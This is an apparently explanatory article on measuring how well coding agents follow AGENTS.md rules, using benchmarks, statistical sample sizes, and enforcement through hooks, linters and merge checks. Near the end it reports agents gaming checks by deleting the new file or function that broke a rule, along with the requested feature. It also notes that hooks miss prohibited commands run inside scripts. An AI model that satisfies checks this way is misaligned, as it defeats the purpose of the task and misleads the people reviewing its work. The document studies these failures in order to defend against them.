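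Each checkpoint would do every task both with and without the rule "Run the tests with `make test` before you finish", because training could change the agent's habits, its responsiveness to the rule, or both. If checking declines without the rule but stays common with it, training has changed only the agent's habits, and a line in AGENTS.md can make up for that. If checking declines in both cases, training has also made the agent less responsive to the rule.

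The researchers should measure D directly. They could copy each session just before the agent submits, then make one copy run the tests first and let the other submit immediately. The difference in pass rates between the two groups would be the effect of the check itself, whereas the estimate from *CodeMidas* is complicated by other habits that accompany careful attempts. If the extra check counted toward the agent's normal turn limit, the result would also reflect the turns it uses up.

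The scoring should record whether a check ran after the last edit, whether it tested the new behaviour, what the agent did if the check failed, and whether the final message described the check accurately. Detecting a rise from 84% to 92%, about the size Mehta and Chen found, would take roughly 260 independent test sessions per checkpoint for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It is just as important to repeat the training, because a single training run can drift in one direction by chance, and more test sessions would not reveal this.

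## How to profile adherence rule by rule

A team that has written six rules, one of which is to run the tests, needs to know which ones its agent neglects and why. An overall compliance rate doesn't show this. Voria and colleagues found a mean of 59.8%, but hardly any of the rules they checked had a rate close to that. Benchmarks that report one or two scores per model have the same problem.

### What an overall score hides

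*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Each task combined instructions from several sources, such as the system prompt, the user's messages, a context file, a Skill, notes saved from earlier sessions and tool descriptions. GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times and proposed yes-or-no checks based on those attempts, and people helped review the resulting lists. The tasks had 7,098 checks in total, an average of 32.7 each. Three language models judged every session, and the researchers averaged their scores.

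Let N be the number of tasks and Kᵢ the number of checks that apply in task i. Let rᵢₖ be 1 if the agent passed check k in that task and 0 if it didn't. The check success rate is the average share of checks passed per task:

CSR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ rᵢₖ

The instance success rate replaces the inner average with a product, which is 1 only if the agent passed every check. It is therefore the share of perfect tasks:

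ISR = (1/N) Σᵢ Πₖ rᵢₖ

The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of checks and completed 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks perfectly. Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. With an average of 32.7 checks per task, it would have completed about 0.6% of tasks perfectly (0.856^32.7) if its failures were independent. It actually completed 28.1%, so its failures must cluster in some tasks.

Mixing easy and hard checks within each task can't explain this, because it makes perfect tasks rarer. Two checks with pass rates of 100% and 50% are both passed half the time, compared with 56% of the time if each has a pass rate of 75%. Some checks never applied, which shortens the lists, but independent failures would leave 28.1% of tasks perfect only if the lists shrank to about eight checks. More likely, some tasks are much harder than others, or one mistake fails several checks at once. In the sessions that weren't perfect,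 Opus 4.5 passed about 80% of the checks.

Breaking the scores down by source shows where the failures were. These are the results for Opus 4.5 in two of the harnesses:

| Source of the instruction | Kilo: checks passed | Kilo: all passed | Droid: checks passed | Droid: all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91.0% | 37.1% | 97.2% | 67.1% |
| Reminders inserted by the harness | 95.8% | 86.9% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
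| User's messages | 85.6% | 70.1% | 97.6% | 85.5% |
| AGENTS.md | 98.8% | 91.7% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Tool descriptions | 93.6% | 54.2% | 94.2% | 62.7% |

In Kilo, only 20.0% of this model's tasks were perfect overall, yet it followed everything in AGENTS.md in 91.7% of the tasks where that file applied. A team that chose a model by its overall score would be choosing mostly on system prompts and tool use. Ding and colleagues selected rules with a clear yes-or-no answer, such as naming conventions and import order, and didn't measure how often agents would have complied without those rules, so the high AGENTS.md figure doesn't show that agents are especially obedient to context files.

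OctoBench also includes 32 tasks in which two sources of instructions contradict each other on a single point. Depending on the model, agents followed the system prompt over the context file in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user over the context file in 67% to 96%. Huang and colleagues instead found that the three sources rank equally. The OctoBench sample is small, and averages over it can hide differences between rules. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, Opus 4.5 followed the system prompt 55% of the time overall, but it always did so when the system prompt prohibited `git reset --hard`, a command that can erase work, and only half the time when it prohibited emoji.

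In another experiment, Ding and colleagues took sessions with some failed checks and added those checks to the user's request as explicit requirements. The share of perfect sessions rose by 7 to 17 percentage points in the four models tested, but the highest share was still only 45.6%.

Even the headline scores are unstable. MiniMax (2026), which helped build the benchmark and makes two of the tested models, published a leaderboard on which Opus 4.5 completed 36.2% of tasks perfectly, eight percentage points more than in the paper.

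Newer models have since replaced all eight. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them newer, on 100 software projects, each built over about seven turns with about 13 checks per turn. The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the requirements, and most models met every requirement in fewer than 10% of turns. Several of the researchers work at the company that makes GLM-5.2. Compliance fell as the sessions went on, though less for rules in the context file than for the user's instructions.

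Huang and colleagues scored compliance rule by rule and found rates between 72.1% and 85.9% across 12 models, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. They also ran tasks with rules withheld to see what agents do by default. Every model did worse on the rules that oppose these defaults, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, and three pairs of models with adjacent ranks swapped places when only those rules were counted. A fair comparison of two agents therefore needs baseline rates as well as compliance rates.

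### From a context file to measurements

The first step in profiling is to split the file into single rules. The third invented rule, "Do not use the requests library. Use httpx", contains two, because code that fetches data with Python's built-in `urllib` follows the first and breaks the second. Headings can also limit where a rule applies. In Sharma's example, the line "Use pytest" appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", so it doesn't apply to the front end. The ContextCov tool therefore rewrites each rule as a complete sentence that includes its headings.

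Each rule then needs a trigger and a pass condition precise enough for a program to apply:

| Rule | Trigger | Pass condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. snake_case | The agent adds a function or variable | Every new name is in snake_case | Changed lines |
| 2. Commit format | The agent makes a commit | The message has the form type(scope): summary | Commit history |
| 3. `httpx` | The agent adds code that fetches data over the web | The new code uses `httpx` and not `requests` | Changed lines |
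| 4. Run tests | The agent changes code and ends its turn | `make test` ran to completion after the last edit | Trajectory |
| 5. Generated files | The task requires a change to generated code | Only the generator wrote to `generated/` | Trajectory |
| 6. Ask before deleting | The task requires deleting a file | The agent asked before the deletion | Trajectory |

The triggers for rules 5 and 6 depend on the task rather than on what the agent does. If an actual deletion triggered rule 6, an agent that asked and received no answer would never delete anything, so its obedience wouldn't count. The rule would also change which sessions are counted, so the rates with and without it would describe different cases. Choosing tasks that require a deletion avoids both problems.

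The checker for rule 4 should also record whether the tests passed and what the agent did next, since an agent can run them and ignore a failure.

Depending on the rule, evidence of adherence comes from files or from the trajectory. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules from 64 popular projects by what a checker would have to observe. File contents were enough to check 38% of the rules, and a single action, such as one command, was enough for 29%. Another 16%, such as "run the tests before committing", depended on the order of several actions or on how data moved between them. The other 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or tone, which only a person or a language model can judge.

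The next step is to run the same tasks with and without each rule, starting every session from a fresh copy of the project. In the runs without the rule, a neutral line of similar length can take its place. The team then records six things for each rule:

- the compliance rate with the rule in the file
- the baseline rate without it
- the uplift
- the added cost, in tokens, tool calls or time
- the change in the share of tasks solved
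- the compliance rate early and late in the session.

The last of these matters because an average over a whole session can hide a decline like the one that McMillan found.

### A worked profile

All the numbers in this table are invented. They assume 100 triggered sessions with each rule and 100 without it.

| Rule | With rule | Without | Uplift (points) | Added tool calls | Tasks solved (points) | Early / late |
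|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. snake_case | 99% | 98% | +1 | 0 | 0 | 99% / 99% |
| 2. Commit format | 96% | 8% | +88 | 0 | 0 | 97% / 95% |
| 3. `httpx` | 62% | 10% | +52 | 0 | 0 | 84% / 40% |
| 4. Run tests | 46% | 44% | +2 | +0.1 | 0 | end only |
| 5. Generated files | 90% | 30% | +60 | +3.0 | +4 | 91% / 89% |
| 6. Ask before deleting | 12% | 2% | +10 | −0.5 | −8 | 12% / 12% |

Rule 1 has the best compliance rate in the table, but removing it from the file would make almost no difference because the agent already does what it says by default.

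Rule 2 gives the agent information it lacked. Once the agent knows the format, using it takes no extra work, and the rule can stay as it is.

The agent also responds to rule 3, but much less reliably late in the session. The rule may lose influence as the prompt grows, or the later code may be of a different type, as it was in McMillan's dashboard task. Comparing early and late code of the same type would help distinguish these explanations.

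Rule 4 has a middling compliance rate like rule 3, but for a different reason. The agent runs the tests in nearly half of all sessions whether or not the file mentions them, so the rule has no visible effect. Yang and colleagues saw much the same pattern with required checks in the agents they tested.

Rule 5 works, but it adds an average of three tool calls per session. That average includes sessions in which the agent would have left the generated files alone anyway. The rule changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of sessions, so it added an average of 3.0 / 0.60, or five, calls in those sessions. This calculation assumes that the rule affects the number of calls only by changing that behaviour.

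Obeying rule 6 seems to keep the agent from finishing some tasks. The agent asked a question in ten more sessions out of 100 and finished eight fewer tasks, as one would expect if nobody was there to answer. The sessions were also slightly shorter, so extra work doesn't explain the drop.

### How many sessions are enough

A rule can look perfectly kept in a small sample even if the agent sometimes breaks it. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows which true adherence rates are compatible with a result. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least as high would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the agent follows a rule in three out of three sessions, the lower end is 29%, because 0.29³ is about 0.025. For ten out of ten, it is 69%. For nine out of ten, the interval runs from 55% to 99.7%.

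Comparing two conditions takes more sessions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

sessions, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 81 sessions per condition. Telling 52% from 60% takes about 600.

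The large uplifts in the invented profile are therefore reliable, but the small differences could be chance. For rule 4, a measured uplift of 2 points with 100 sessions per condition is compatible with a true uplift anywhere from −12 to +16 points. If the agent normally solves 60% of its tasks, the 8-point drop for rule 6 could also be chance, and the explanation of that row remains a guess until the team runs more sessions.

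Testing six rules by removing one at a time requires seven versions of the file, or 567 sessions at 81 per version. A design that needs fewer sessions includes or omits each rule at random in every session, independently of the others. Each rule is then present in about half of the sessions, so 162 sessions are enough for all six comparisons. This works only if the tasks trigger every rule and the rules don't affect one another. Six comparisons at the 5% level also carry a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if no rule has any effect and the tests are independent. Testing each rule at the 0.05/6 level (about 0.8%) lowers that chance to about 5%.

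All these calculations treat observations as independent, but observations from the same session seldom are. An agent that forgets a marker comment in one function will often forget it in the next. If each session contains m observations with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten sessions with 16 functions each give 160 observations, but at a correlation of 0.5 they carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per session.

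Repeated runs of the same task are also not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the confidence interval too narrow. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had agents repair rule violations in 25 pull requests, five times each. In one condition the repair rate was 69%. Treating the 125 runs as independent gives an interval from 60% to 76%. Wynter also used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 25 pull requests at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate from all their runs. That interval runs from 54% to 82%, about as wide as one from 40 independent runs. Adding tasks would have narrowed it more than adding runs of the same tasks.

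Checkers add their own errors, as the review of those used by Voria and colleagues showed. Let h again be the share of obedient cases that a checker approves, and f the share of disobedient ones that it wrongly approves. If the true compliance rate is t, the observed rate is

th + (1 − t)f,

so t equals the observed rate minus f, divided by h − f. The observed uplift is the true uplift times h − f. With h at 90% and f at 40%, a real uplift of 60 points would appear as 30. A team can estimate h and f by having someone label a sample of cases by hand, including cases that the checker passed.

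Language-model judges need the same treatment. In an early audit by Huang and colleagues, the judge agreed with people on 69.0% of verdicts, and with a different model used as a replacement judge on only 62.1%. Disagreement this large could hide a real difference in adherence between two rules.

### Separating cost from reward

A profile can show that an agent neglects a rule without showing whether it does so because the rule adds work or because following it doesn't help with the task. In real files, a rule's content determines both how much work it adds and how it affects success. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could vary these separately by keeping one rule and changing only the project around it.

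The rule could be "Run `./check` before you finish each fix." In each session, the agent fixes four bugs, one after another. The first request also asks it to run the script, so every agent sees how long the script takes and what it reports. For the other three bugs, only the standing instruction, if present, calls for the script. The script varies in two ways:

- It takes either two seconds or ten minutes.
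- It reports either mistakes that the hidden tests would also catch or only spelling mistakes in comments.

Testing these with and without the rule makes eight conditions. Both versions should print the same amount of text. The time limit should also be long enough for agents to finish even with the slow script. Otherwise, the time it takes to obey would again affect the chance of success.

Here is an invented set of results, showing the uplift from the rule for the last three bugs:

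| | Script finds errors that matter | Script finds only spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 70 points | 60 points |
| Ten minutes | 60 points | 10 points |

In this example, the slow script reduces the uplift by 10 points when it is useful and by 50 when it isn't. Slowness would then matter mainly for rules that don't help the agent pass the tests. The two columns would match if agents responded only to speed, and the two rows would match if they responded only to usefulness. Equal uplifts in all four cells would count against both explanations.

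The estimate of each factor's average effect is based on every session, so the design needs relatively few sessions. Detecting that the effect of cost depends on usefulness takes about four times as many sessions as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Finding out whether reinforcement learning taught the agent to respond this way would require repeating the experiment on training checkpoints.

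### Finding violations automatically

Writing a checker for every rule takes time, but a language model can do a first pass. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts explicit rules from an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions and predicts which steps the task should require. A language model then compares each trajectory with the rules and predicted steps and explains any violation it finds.

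Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service sessions by three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score for the outcome in 58 sessions, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of those (83%). In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate flights. The agent cancelled the right ones but never checked the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

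The 83% also needs splitting by rule. Of that model's 723 violations, 449 broke a rule against putting text for the customer in the same message as a tool call, which usually makes no difference to the customer. Only 30 were skipped checks. AgentPex also identified the missing confirmation in the flight example by comparing the agent's actions with steps predicted by another model, not with a written rule.

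People reviewed 13 of the reported violations and found no false alarms, but with so few cases, the exact confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still extends up to 25%. They reviewed only two cases that the tool had marked as compliant, too few to show how many violations it misses. One mistake can also count against an agent under several headings.

The method costs about two cents and takes about 139 seconds per session, so a team can scan all its old sessions for rules that seem to fail. It can then write proper checkers for those rules and measure their baselines.

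### Which rules to leave, reword or enforce

A rule with a large uplift and few failures, such as the one on commit messages, can stay as text. A team can delete rules that show no uplift because the agent already complies, particularly if a linter covers them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes repeating linter-checked style rules in context files as a common mistake, since they use up space and may distract from more important rules. McMillan's experiment suggests that a few extra lines do little harm, so deleting them is mostly tidying. The team should keep the linter, because a new model may not follow the deleted rules without being told.

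Rewording is worth trying when a rule clearly has some effect but often fails. The best-supported change is to replace a condition with a command, which gained about 14 points with Opus 5 in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 170 sessions per wording, more than many teams will want to run for one line. Rewording is less promising for a rule like the one on running tests, where the agent behaves the same with and without it.

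For rules with little or no uplift, and for those where a single violation does serious damage, a program can do the enforcing. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) argues for moving conventions out of long instruction files and into the linter, so that neither the agent nor the person reviewing its work has to remember them. There are three main places to put such a check:

- A hook runs during the session. When it blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again, as *YUL* (2026) explains. Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf all offer hooks, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026).
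- A linter examines the code itself, either during the session or afterwards.
- A merge check runs when somebody proposes to add a change to the project, and prevents the merge if it fails.

For the invented file, a linter could reject any import of `requests` and recommend `httpx`. A hook could run `make test` when the agent is about to stop and return any failures. A merge check could run the tests again to keep failing code out of the project, though it wouldn't make the agent test its work. To protect generated files, a hook could block direct edits, and a merge check could rerun the generator and compare the results.

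If a person is watching, the harness can enforce the deletion rule by requiring approval before any deletion. If nobody is, the team could change the rule so that the agent moves unwanted files to a folder for later review. The agent could then follow the rule and still finish its task.

### How well enforcement works

In the best direct comparison, Sharma ran GPT-5.2 on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each project had an AGENTS.md that a language model had written from its documentation and settings, and ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks. With the text alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 88.3% when the checks also ran and returned their findings to the agent for up to five rounds. With the checks, the agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs (57.3% instead of 53.0%), but the average session took 422 seconds instead of 328.

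When another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, criticised each patch, 50.3% of the final patches had no violations, fewer than with no criticism.

The 88.3% overstates adherence because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the result. It measures compliance with the checks, which are sometimes wrong. Human annotators confirmed 82.8% of a sample of violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code. ContextCov also applies vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks every other package manager throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant it for one folder.

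Wynter's experiment tested feedback on finished pull requests, as a merge check would give it. The 25 pull requests contained 31 planted violations of project rules, such as a module that imported something its layer wasn't allowed to use. Agents in Claude Code either reviewed the change on their own or received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings located each problem and stated what the repair should achieve. A repair counted only if it kept the feature and the code still compiled.

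| Model | Alone | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Wynter's company makes the checker. The agents working alone also had to discover most of the rules themselves, so the gap exaggerates what a checker would add to a well-written context file. Still, the result shows that agents can usually repair a violation once they know where it is. Nine free linters and similar programs, run with their standard settings, together detected only 8 of the 31 violations, so a team that wants to enforce its own architecture has to write its own checks.

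Agents can also satisfy a check in ways that defeat its purpose. In Wynter's experiment, they often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it, along with the feature the pull request was meant to add. Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone and in 17 when given the checker's findings. The number fell to zero once the checker also reported deleted files. Even then, agents in some Python projects kept the file but deleted the function that broke the rule, and the checker didn't detect it.

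An incomplete check can make an agent do worse. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. In four of five runs with the checker, Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole problem in every run without the checker.

Hooks have a different weakness, because they check the agent's tool calls but not everything those calls trigger. They can miss a prohibited command that runs inside a script. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to monitor actions in the operating system instead. They replayed 190 recorded traces, 114 of which contained a violation, and counted a case as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation or if the system left permitted work alone. ActPlane handled 75.8% correctly, compared with 45.3% for the kind of pattern matching that hooks usually do, but it interfered with 18 of the 76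 traces without a violation.

Much of ActPlane's advantage came from its messages. When they included the broken rule and how to comply with it, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal. A team that writes a hook should therefore take as much care with the message as with the test.

The improvement was much smaller in complete coding tasks. ActPlane raised the compliance score by 2.8 points on 21 OctoBench tasks with rules that the operating system can observe. Somebody also has to turn each rule into something a program can recognise. Of the 1,127 observable rules in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, only 26.4% contained everything a checker would need. Most of the others depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". Rules about the order of actions, which include most requirements to test before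 committing, were the least complete, and 95% of them needed details from the project or the current task.
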